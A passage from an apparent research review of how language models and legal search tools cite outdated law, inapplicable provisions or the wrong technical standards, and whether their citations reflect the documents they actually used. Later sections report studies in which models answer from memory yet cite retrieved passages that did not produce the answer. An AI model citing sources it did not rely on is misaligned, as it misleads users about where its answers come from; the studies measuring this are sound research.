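Web search helped some models far more than others. With web search, the average score for the right outcome on questions governed by older law was 0.20 to 0.24 higher for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Searches may return current pages more often, but old versions of statutes may also be harder to find online. Without web search, the difference between older and newer events was small and not statistically significant, and Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for a preference for newer law as mixed. The amendments in their test were mostly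 obscure, so the stronger preference in the Chinese study may be partly because the Code is well known.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026) summarises LawShift, a benchmark on amended statutes, on which models used outdated concepts from their training data instead of following the new provisions. A general preference for new law can't explain this result. Models may instead favour the version they learned best, which can be older or newer than the one that applies.

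### The same section number with different text

Most amendments leave the section number unchanged, so a citation can look correct while the answer relies on the wrong version. Article 219 of the French tax code still sets the standard rate of corporate tax, but that rate fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, use this example to show why "Article 219" alone doesn't identify a rule.

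Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much worse models do without the version of a law that applied to a case. They gave 13 open models the facts of Thai court cases and the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood at the time or as they stand now. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale used for the Thai bar exam. When the law had since been amended, scores were 0.25 points lower with the current text than with the earlier one. When the law had since been repealed, there was no current text to supply, and scores were 0.79 points lower.

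Models scored 0.45 points lower with the current text when the amendment had changed the rule that decided the question, but no lower when it had changed only the wording. In one case from 2014, a woman had died and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The law at the time did not count siblings as heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. With the current text, a model wrongly allowed the claim.

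Checking section numbers would miss most citations of the wrong version. When the rule had changed, the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the 53 legal benchmarks the researchers examined graded whether a model had used the right version.

### Searching by date

Date-filtered retrieval finds the date of the relevant events in the question, discards every version of a law that was not in force then, and searches the rest. Prior and colleagues tried two search methods. One matched the meaning of the question to the text of the provisions, and the other had the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. With either method, every model did better on every question type than when it answered from memory. The two methods gave similar results on single provisions, but when a question needed several, Claude Opus 4.5 applied the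 right versions in 66.7% of answers with the table of contents and 52.4% with text matching.

Cymbler and colleagues report a much larger effect. Eleven models answered 209 questions about past values in the French tax code, such as thresholds and allowances. Their accuracy averaged 3.0% from memory, 2.7% with the current text of the right article and 98.3% with date-filtered search. The first two figures are low largely by design, because the researchers dropped every question that any tested model answered correctly in four attempts from memory, and the current text did not contain the answer to all but one of the rest. The 98.3% is more informative, because models could almost always read off the right value once they had the right version. The task was fairly easy in other ways, since each question gave a date and 84% contained the article number.

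The Thai results are a more realistic guide to what search can achieve on whole cases. Models scored 0.47 points higher on repealed law and 0.11 points higher on amended law when they searched the law in force at the time instead of current law. But the search found only 48% of the sections the court had relied on, and models that rarely used it gained nothing.

A filter also needs the right date. Fan and colleagues describe a Chinese inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 over whether an audio-recorded will could override a notarised one. The old Inheritance Law gave notarised wills priority, but the Civil Code ended that. Their system filtered by the period of the dispute and correctly applied the old law, while the systems they compared it with applied the Civil Code. Choosing the date was easy in this case because any date in that period leads to the same law.

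The supply contract from 2019 is harder, because the dates of the contract, the missed delivery and the court hearing can lead to different laws. A system that filtered by the date of the contract would wrongly apply the Contract Law to a delivery missed in 2022. Even a filter that used the right date would remove the Code when an exception lets it apply to earlier events. Before the search, a person or the model has to work out which event counts and whether an exception applies.

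## Citing the wrong provision or standard on the right topic

A model can use the right country's law in the right version and still cite the wrong provision, as when it cites the 30-day appeal rule for someone who sued a federal agency. In tests on court cases, language models often accepted a related provision that the court had not applied. Most of these tests cannot show whether a model accepted the provision because it is common, because its wording resembles the facts, or because the model accepts most provisions it is offered.

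### How a related provision can fail to apply

A special rule may override a general one. Article 1361 of the French Civil Code, for example, allows some other kinds of evidence to replace a written document. A French court used a phrase from that article when it found that a copy of a loan offer was only partial proof of the contract. But the loan was consumer credit, which has its own rules of proof in a separate code. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) gave the passage to a program trained to detect uses of the Civil Code, which labelled it as applying Article 1361 with a confidence of 0.87. Two of their three legal experts disagreed because of the special rules.

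It isn't always obvious that two provisions overlap. In South Korea, a person who uses opium fits both Article 201 of the Criminal Act, which carries up to five years in prison, and Article 60 of the Narcotics Control Act, which carries up to ten years or a fine. *A Method for Detecting Legal Article Competition for Korean Criminal Law* (An, Rhim and Kim, 2024) describes a rule as a set of conditions plus a legal consequence. Two rules compete if their consequences differ and the conditions of one include those of the other. This definition identifies the conflict but doesn't settle which rule prevails. Readers also can't find the conflict from Articles 201 and 60 alone, because Article 60 refers only to "narcotic drugs" and it is Article 2 that includes opium among them.

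Closely related provisions appear near each other and differ in one element. In the Indian Penal Code, which India replaced in 2024, Section 341 punishes wrongful restraint and Section 342 punishes wrongful confinement. Section 302 punishes murder, and Section 304 punishes culpable homicide that does not amount to murder.

Finally, a provision may fit the facts except for one condition. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, discuss a case in which two officers of an Indian bank allegedly inserted a false clause into the minutes of a meeting. Section 465, on forgery in general, applies. Section 467 covers only the forgery of documents such as wills and valuable securities, so it does not apply to the minutes. A model that had merely learned to prefer the more specific rule would wrongly cite Section 467, which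 carries a possible life sentence.

### Predicting statutes from the facts of a case

In statute prediction, a program reads the facts of a decided case and names the provisions involved. Researchers have tried trained classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled cases and choose from a fixed list of provisions, and general language models, which are prompted without that training. For a classifier, researchers can measure how common a provision is by counting the labelled cases that involve it. The equivalent for a language model is how often the provision appeared in its pretraining data, which these studies did not measure.

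#### Rare and similar sections in Indian law

Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on 42,835 Indian cases and the 100 most frequently used sections of the Penal Code. Across sections, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of training cases.

That is a real but moderate relationship. A straight-line fit to the number of training cases would explain about a fifth of the variation between sections (0.47 squared is 0.22). Sections with several close siblings also tended to score poorly. The researchers found 67 pairs of sections whose texts were very similar by an automatic measure. A rare section may also have close siblings, so the correlation alone does not separate the two effects.

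The dataset also leaves out more than 400 of the code's least-used sections, where a shortage of examples should do the most harm. Other datasets have similar gaps. In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had legal experts choose seven distinct sections of the same code, so their dataset includes Section 302 but not the related Sections 300 and 304. A high score on it would be weak evidence that a model can tell murder from a lesser homicide.

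Pawar and colleagues also found that some case descriptions contained the section numbers to be predicted, so they hid every number in the text before testing. This also removed some dates and sums of money.

#### Language models that accept too much

On a sample of 1,000 Indian cases, the trained classifier scored 0.470 when every prediction counted equally and 0.331 when every section counted equally. GPT-4o mini scored 0.405 and 0.269. Both did worse on the second measure, which gives rare sections more weight. But GPT-4o mini was given only the five sections that the classifier had ranked highest for each case, so its weakness on rare sections may come from that shortlist.

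The researchers ran the same comparison on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with a shortlist of three articles per case, of which an average of 1.44 were correct. When GPT-4o mini had to list common points before answering, it found 87.6% of the correct articles, but only 47.4% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 2.7 of the three articles per case.

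The prompt probably contributed, because it defined an article as applicable if at least one event or condition in the facts resembled one in the article. A legal rule normally applies only when all its conditions are met. Under the prompt's looser definition, the bank officers' false minutes would satisfy Section 467 because they involve forgery.

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration*, used a stricter prompt that required every element of an article to match. In their system, a trained classifier shortlisted three articles and GPT-4o chose among them. The table compares the system's accuracy, in percent, with that of the classifier alone and GPT-4o alone.

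| System | Chinese criminal cases | European human rights cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 75.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 21.6 |
| Classifier, then GPT-4o | 87.6 | 83.2 |

Chi and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low accuracy on the European cases to a tendency to predict the most common articles. But GPT-4o found, on average, 85.5% of the correct uses of each article, and a model that named only common articles would have scored badly on this measure because every article counts equally. Its precision was just 54.9%, which suggests that it named too many articles, both common and rare.

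The combined system's success depended on separating articles that match the facts from articles that decide the case. GPT-4o first checked which shortlisted articles matched, then chose the most relevant of them. For example, breaking into a house and wrecking it may fit the articles on both intrusion and property damage, but if the case is about serious damage, the property damage article applies. When the researchers removed the choosing step, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 59.5% on the Chinese cases and from 83.2% to 28.7% on the European ones.

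#### Confusable articles in Chinese criminal law

In the Chinese cases, 56.2% of the language model's errors arose when it checked whether an article matched, and 43.8% when it chose among the matches. Chi and colleagues give two reasons for the matching errors but do not report how many errors each explains. The model confused the scope of similar terms, such as "toxic and harmful food" and "food not meeting safety standards", which belong to different articles. It also mishandled cases where additional regulations settle how two articles relate.

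In the European cases, 81.2% of the errors arose at the choosing step. One case nearly fits the commonness explanation. Officials had seized a man's car, and the Moldovan authorities told him they could not help. Both the trained classifier and GPT-4o, working alone, chose Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which is associated with a great many cases at this court. The correct provision was Article 1 of Protocol 1, which protects property. But the man also could get no remedy, which sounds like a complaint about fairness, so the wording of the facts may have contributed to the error as much as the article's frequency did. Changing only the description of the authorities' reply would help separate the two causes.

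### Misapplied statutes in Korean cases

A model may find it easier to recognise that someone else has misapplied a statute than to choose the right one itself, because it has a specific claim to check. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test built from Korean court decisions, asks models whether prepared statements about a case are true or false. Some of the false statements contain a "statutory misapplication", which means they apply a provision that is irrelevant to the facts or whose conditions are not met. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the statements and their labels.

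Across 13 models, F1 scores on misapplication ranged from 0.326 for A.X-3.1-Light to 0.822 for GPT-5.4. The lowest scores are no better than a model would get by giving the same answer every time, which is about 0.33 if half the statements are true. The models did better on statements about invented facts or authorities, averaging about 0.71 compared with 0.59 on misapplication. GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on those statements.

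The comparison is rough because the misapplication score is based on only 130 judgments and most of the models were small. The definition of misapplication also includes crude mistakes, such as applying criminal law to a civil dispute. A model could catch all of those and still confuse two neighbouring articles of the same code.

### Legal wording that a court did not apply

Shared wording can mislead a program even when neither provision is common. An and colleagues gave a standard search program a draft Korean article on threatening people with sexual images of children. One of the closest matches was a provision on seizing products from the national mint, because both texts punish intimidation.

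Floro and colleagues measured how often this kind of resemblance leads to error. They paired 1,015 passages from French court decisions with articles of the Civil Code, and asked whether the court had applied the article without citing it. Legal experts answered yes for 450 pairs and no for 565. The researchers' best system combined four language models with classifiers trained on the experts' answers, and was right 77% of the time. It also produced 66 false positives, in which it wrongly concluded that the court had applied the article:

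| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The article's wording was present, but the court did not apply it | 37 | 56% |
| Right field of law, wrong rule | 28 | 42% |
| Other | 1 | 2% |

The larger group includes passages that only report one party's argument. In another passage, a commercial lease had copied the Civil Code's list of major repairs almost word for word, but the court was interpreting the lease, so the obligation did not come from the article. The 28 errors in the other group are near misses in the sense used here, because the right rule was a related article or a special regime such as consumer credit. The system's average confidence was 0.75 for the larger group and 0.76 for the near misses, so a user could not have used it to tell them apart.

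Ten general language models answered the same questions without training on the experts' answers. The correct answer was yes for 44% of the pairs, but the models answered yes for between 22% and 96% of them, and six of the ten did so for at least 84%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of the ten scored 0.31, while a simple trained program that compared word frequencies scored 0.41.

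The test was unusually hard for language models because the researchers kept only pairs for which OpenAI's o3 had answered yes, so every wrong pairing had already fooled a strong model. The models tested were also fairly small open ones, with at most 70 billion parameters, and newer models may be more selective.

The first two experts agreed on only 66.6% of the pairs, and a third expert decided the rest. Of the system's 66 false positives, 45 were pairs on which the first two had disagreed. Some of these false positives may therefore be defensible readings of the law, and a test that allows only one right answer can exaggerate how often a model is wrong about applicability.

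### What models do when the right holding is missing

Demir tested whether models would say when several cases are related to a lawyer's point but none supports it. The test measures which holding a court cited, not which law governs a dispute, so it is evidence about whether models abstain when the right answer is absent.

It uses 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions, the test portion of a collection called CaseHOLD. In each excerpt, the court cites a case and summarises its holding, the legal point the case decided. CaseHOLD hides that summary, and a model must pick it from five similarly worded options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was correct. In 1,670 randomly selected excerpts, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

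In one altered item, a court had written that its role did not include introducing a remedy that, in hindsight, would have been better for the appellant. All six general language models chose a plausible-sounding holding from a different case, that a remedy sought too late is treated like a claim raised too late.

Demir compared these models with four "decision models", which are also built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. All figures in the table are percentages.

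| Model | Correct on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| d1-ultra | 84.9 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 |
| **General language models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
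| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

The general language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no right one. Accuracy on the original test predicted this rate poorly. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider were almost equally accurate on that test, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding much more often when the right one was missing.

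#### The cost of caution

Jev was the most cautious of the ten, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the items that did have a correct holding. A low rate of wrong picks means little unless we also know how often the model abstains when a correct holding is available. Qwen3-8B, a small model that Demir tested separately, picked a wrong holding in 21.8% of the items that had no correct one, but it rejected the correct holding 58.1% of the time when there was one. After training on labelled examples, it rejected the correct holding 7.2% of the time, but its rate of wrong picks rose to 38.1%.

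A user can make a decision model more cautious by requiring a higher probability before accepting any holding, but the model will then abstain unnecessarily more often. When Demir set pplx-decider to abstain wrongly as often as Gemini did, it still detected fewer of the missing holdings (57.7%, compared with 62.2% for Gemini).

#### Requiring two models to agree

Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same answer, and sending the remaining items to a person. On the 3,720 items in this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while correct results barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%. The share of items sent to a person even though the correct holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost.

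Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong citation is. Demir scores each arrangement as

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

where k is the harm of a wrong citation compared with an unnecessary review. With k = 1, Gemini alone costs 21.4 per 100 items and the pair costs 22.1. With k = 5, the costs are 95.0 and 59.7. The pair is better once k exceeds about 1.08, so a lawyer who considers a wrong citation even slightly worse than a wasted check should prefer it. Demir knows of no study that estimates k for legal research.

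The formula understates the work, because it does not count reviews of items that had no correct holding. The rates also depend on how often the correct holding is missing, which Demir set at 31%. In a collection where it was seldom missing, there would be fewer wrong citations to prevent.

#### Knowing the case and reading the passage

Some of the models could have recognised the cases from their training. When Demir showed only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, the strongest models chose the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. But the models did not need this knowledge to answer, since hiding case names and citations in the full passages lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points.

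The wrong picks don't show that models prefer famous authorities, because Demir chose the replacement holdings for their similar wording and did not compare how often courts cite them. The general language models also ran with little or no reasoning, and most were their developers' cheaper versions. The strongest models might abstain more often, though more reasoning does not reliably help. In practice, authority can also be missing for other reasons, such as when a court has overruled the case or the case comes from another jurisdiction.

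### A car standard for a railway system

A topic can also have both a general technical standard and separate standards for different industries. IEC 61508 is a general standard for functional safety, which concerns dangerous failures of electrical and electronic systems. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety terminology, explains that ISO 26262 extends functional safety to road vehicles. European railways have their own standards, including EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists in a discussion of AI on railways.

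Suppose an engineer in Europe is designing the electronic controller that lowers the barriers at a level crossing and asks a model which functional safety standard to follow. The model cites ISO 26262, which is a real functional safety standard but covers road vehicles. The question mentions cars, but the controller is part of the railway's equipment, so the engineer should start with the EN 50126 family.

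The mistake would affect the engineer's calculations as well as the citation. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they could control it, and these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. The railway standards use Safety Integrity Levels, which are based on a tolerable rate of hazards. For level 4, the strictest, the rate for each function must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or less than one hazard in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. An automotive rating would not show that the barrier controller meets this limit.

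A tester could pair this question with one about a unit inside a car that warns the driver of a closed crossing. Both questions mention cars, trains and barriers, but ISO 26262 applies only to the second. A model that cited it for both would be ignoring where the system is installed. A third question could be about the unit's camera missing the crossing lights in bright sunlight although no part has failed. The relevant standard would then be ISO 21448, another car standard, which covers risks from a system's performance limits.

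#### Checking a standard against a list

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to work out how an engineered system could cause harm. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, they warn that such tools, without safeguards, may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, a failure they describe as familiar to users. Their tool checks cited standards against a reference list and flags those it cannot verify. It will not release a PDF or email a report while errors remain, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

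A simple list of standards would catch an invented standard but not the mistake at the level crossing, because ISO 26262 would be on the list, so the check also has to consider the type of system. The tool's ready-made starting material covers cars, medical devices, aviation and industrial systems, but not railways, so a railway engineer would have less help keeping the analysis within the right field.

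Tetteh and colleagues also gave the models written rules, including one against fabrication, and the results suggest that such rules can help. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including made-up citations and overconfident conclusions, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 without any rules to 1.85 with the tool's 21 rules, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The score combines several kinds of failure, so it does not measure how often models cite the wrong standard or how much the rules reduce that mistake.

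#### Using a standard and choosing one

Other tests involving standards begin after someone has chosen the standard. *SAFARI* (2026) tests models on hazard analyses for cars under ISO 26262. A model can assign the wrong safety level, but it does not have to decide whether ISO 26262 is the right standard.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, put 7,306 drafting errors into 488 Chinese national standards and asked 14 models to find them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.328 on the main measure, while human reviewers scored 0.664. A multi-agent system raised the best model score to 0.509. Some errors concerned scope, such as a clause about products outside the standard's declared range. The models found explicit errors of scope and structure more easily than errors that required comparing sections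 or judging how strongly a requirement should be worded.

Reading a scope clause correctly is necessary but not sufficient for choosing a standard. A model could recognize that a clause on trains does not belong in a standard for cars, and still cite the car standard to the railway engineer because it didn't check the scope. Wang and colleagues also describe earlier research on regulatory texts, including CODE-ACCORD, a dataset on building regulations. Such studies typically start with a given set of rules and test whether something complies with them, so they also don't test the choice of rule.

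### Familiar names in privacy, building, accounting and medicine

The same mistake is possible wherever a well-known rule has a limited scope. Each row below gives a situation that the familiar authority covers and a similar one that it does not:

| Familiar authority | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the US law on health information | A hospital's patient records | Data a person enters into a fitness app that has no link to a doctor or insurer |
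| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A Canadian online shop that targets customers in France | The same shop if it operates and sells only in Canada |
| International Building Code | A five-storey block of flats | A detached two-storey house, where the local law uses the International Residential Code for houses |
| IFRS 16, an international accounting standard on leases | A listed German group's consolidated accounts | A listed US company's accounts, which follow the US standard ASC 842 |
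| A guideline on high blood pressure in adults | A patient aged 50 | A patient aged 8, who needs a children's guideline |

These pairs could serve as test questions. Both versions should include the words that suggest the familiar name, such as "health data" or "lease", so that a model has to use the fact that differs.

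## Whether the source shown is the source that produced the answer

Changing one fact in a question shows whether a model's citation depends on that fact, and a tester can change a retrieved document in the same way to see whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a system retrieves Rule 4(a)(1)(B), answers "60 days" and cites the rule. The tester changes the number in the retrieved text to 75 and asks again. A model that takes its answer from the text will now give 75 days, while one that answers from memory will still give 60 and may still cite the rule. In tests of this kind on general factual questions, open models kept the remembered answer in 1% to 16% of cases.

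### Three properties of a citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was available to the model, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The table shows how citations in answers about the appeal deadline can meet some of these conditions but not others.

| How the model produced the answer and citation | Available? | Supports it? | Caused it? |
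|---|---|---|---|
| Takes "60 days" from the retrieved Rule 4(a)(1)(B) and cites it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls "60 days", then cites the retrieved Rule 4(a)(1)(B) because it matches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recalls "60 days" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(B), which the search did not return | No | Yes | No |
| Takes "30 days" from the retrieved Rule 4(a)(5), on requests for more time, and presents it as the deadline to appeal | Yes | No | Yes |

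Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for answering from memory and then citing a document that fits.

A citation can meet all three conditions and still name a rule that doesn't apply. If the search returns only subparagraph (A) and the model takes "30 days" from it, the attribution is faithful, but the person who sued the Department of Veterans Affairs gets the wrong deadline. Knowing that the attribution is faithful still helps a developer fix the error, because it means the fault lies in the search rather than in the model's memory.

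### Where a familiar rule can enter

Suppose someone asks a system connected to a legal database how long they have to appeal. A common but inapplicable rule can get into the answer at any of five steps.

1. The system turns the question into a search query. If the query is "deadline to appeal a federal civil judgment", it has already lost the fact that the opponent is a federal agency. Memory can also shape the query. *KoBLEX* (2025) describes a system in which a model first writes likely provisions from memory, and the system then searches for real provisions that resemble them. A draft based on the 30-day rule would steer the search towards that rule.
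2. The system searches for documents, usually by how closely their text resembles the query. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that similar text may come from the wrong place or period, or may depend on a special condition that the case doesn't meet.
3. The system ranks the results and keeps the top few. A general guide to appeals may rank above the exception for federal agencies, and the exception may then miss the cut.
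4. The model writes an answer using the question, the retrieved passages and its memory. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may have trained on far more text about the general rule than about the exception, and may follow its training even when the search has found the exception.
5. The model adds citations. It may choose a passage because the wording matches, or cite something that the search never returned. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that commercial systems may write web addresses from memory instead of citing pages they opened.

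Filtering documents by date or court can help with search and ranking, but it cannot stop the model from answering from memory. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that adding search to legal AI has changed the typical error from inventing citations to citing real documents that are out of date or structurally incomplete.

### Errors in the legal research tools of 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial products that search legal databases: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand.

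Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was accurate and relevant, even if it was incomplete. A correct answer was grounded if its main claims cited relevant legal documents that supported them, and misgrounded if it misread a source or cited one that did not apply. For example, it is correct that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is misgrounded. The study counts both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. The researchers defend this broad definition by pointing out that, under a narrow one, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be free of hallucinations.

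Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without search. The 17% for Ask Practical Law AI is a share of all its answers, but 62% of those were refusals or lacked citations. Nearly half of the rest contained a hallucination. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

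Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has received part of the loan back. The Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described the search of a car as lawful under a decision called *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned *Arturo D.*

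In another answer, Lexis+ AI gave the abortion-law standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled, and cited a different case that described the standard. No court had overturned the cited case, so checking its status would not have revealed the problem.

These examples show that the cited cases did not support the answers, but they don't show what produced the answers. Westlaw's tool may have misread *Robers*, or it may have relied on a general pattern about collateral and added the citation afterwards. The researchers could not check this by editing the documents inside the commercial products.

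The error rates are also more than two years old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research website, advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a newer test in which both legal and general AI systems matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy in legal research. That test covered different products, including Alexi and Counsel Stack, so it does not give current error rates for Lexis or Westlaw.

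### When memory and documents disagree

Following the documents is usually better when the search has found the right ones. In an example from *Legal-R1* (2026), a paper on a legal search system, the system with search reproduced the current text of Article 14 of China's Consumer Rights Protection Law, including a clause that protects personal information. Without search, the model produced an older version that lacked the clause. Search raised the scores on 364 of 500 questions that asked for the text of a provision.

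But a model that relies on the documents it is given will also rely on incorrect ones. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing or extending it. Models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with versions in which another model had altered details such as dates and exceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. Guessing would give 25%.

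| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

The models that gained most from correct documents were no better at resisting altered ones, and the two strongest did worst. Molfetta and colleagues call this excessive deference to authority, since the prompt allowed models to disregard misleading text. But the test was harsh, because a model with no other source can detect an altered regulation only if it can recall the original or finds an inconsistency.

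A model that repeats a false date from an altered document is attributing its answer faithfully, although Molfetta and colleagues count the repetition as a failure. Training a model always to follow documents would improve attribution, but the model could then repeat outdated or inapplicable law. Training it to rely on memory over documents would bring back the errors that search is meant to fix.

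### Tests that add words to a document

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model will cite a document because it contains a few words that match the answer. They asked Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents and cite them, questions with answers in Wikipedia. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a different document and asked the question again.

When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document had been chosen at random. The rate was 57% for relevant documents that it hadn't cited before and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

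*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about the actor. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

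This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers had similar rates. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so any improvement was probably smaller than that.

The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another statement. By a loose count that includes citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited these documents 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them. The second figure is 100% because the researchers selected documents the model had already cited. The 55% in the original study is hard to interpret because it has no such control.

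Adding words to a document tests what makes a model cite it rather than what produced the answer. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage and then cited the wrong one. The added words also make the cartoon passage look slightly more like a source for the answer. The results show that a citation can be unreliable evidence of where an answer came from, but they do not show how often models answer from memory.

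### Tests that change the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured more directly whether answers came from the retrieved passages. They replaced a date or number everywhere it appeared in those passages, then attributed an answer to the passages if it gave the new value and to the model's memory if it gave the old one. They discarded answers that contained both values or neither.

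The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. It was 15.7% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so size was not the only influence. The four largest models cited a passage in 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as when they used the documents.

The result depends on how believable the false value is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share was 8.5% when researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may be sensible. In about a quarter of the test records, that model gave the altered value, stated the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. For a legal user this would often be the most useful reply, since it shows that the source and the model's memory conflict.

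When documents were altered to give a new value, Qwen2.5-7B still answered with the old one in 13.2% of cases where it could produce the old value without any documents, compared with 2.9% where it could not. Even in the first group, it usually followed the altered text. The experiment did not include legal rules, but if the same pattern holds for law, a model would be most likely to apply a rule despite a retrieved exception when the rule is familiar.

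#### Why simpler checks miss the problem

Programs that check whether a passage supports a statement could not distinguish answers based on memory from answers based on documents. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with the answer it remembers. This explanation fits ordinary use, where the remembered value matches the one in the rule, such as a deadline of 60 days. In the experiment, however, the cited passages no longer contained the remembered value, so a careful reader could have spotted the mismatch. The programs' failure to detect it is a weakness of the programs rather than an unavoidable limit on checking support.

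Removing passages one at a time, instead of changing them, also did poorly at separating the two kinds of answer, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If several passages contain the 60-day rule, or if the model also learned it in training, the answer stays the same when one passage is removed, whether or not the model had used that passage.

Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the disputed number with and without the documents worked better, with an average score of 0.79. But this comparison mainly measures whether the model already knew the number, not whether it used that knowledge. When Abbas and colleagues used the method to flag citations, weighting missed cases and false alarms equally, it did more harm than good.

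Changing the fact creates a conflict between the text and the model's memory that may not arise in normal use. The test shows which source the model uses when the two disagree, but it may use a different one when they agree. For example, a model could use the text when it states the real rule, yet reject an altered version.

### Swapping the legal authority

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) applied a similar idea to legal decisions. They gave seven open models the facts of a case and asked, for example, whether Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, had been violated. They then kept the facts the same and asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. They did the same with subject areas for US Supreme Court cases and with obligations in confidentiality agreements, usually with 30 cases per comparison.

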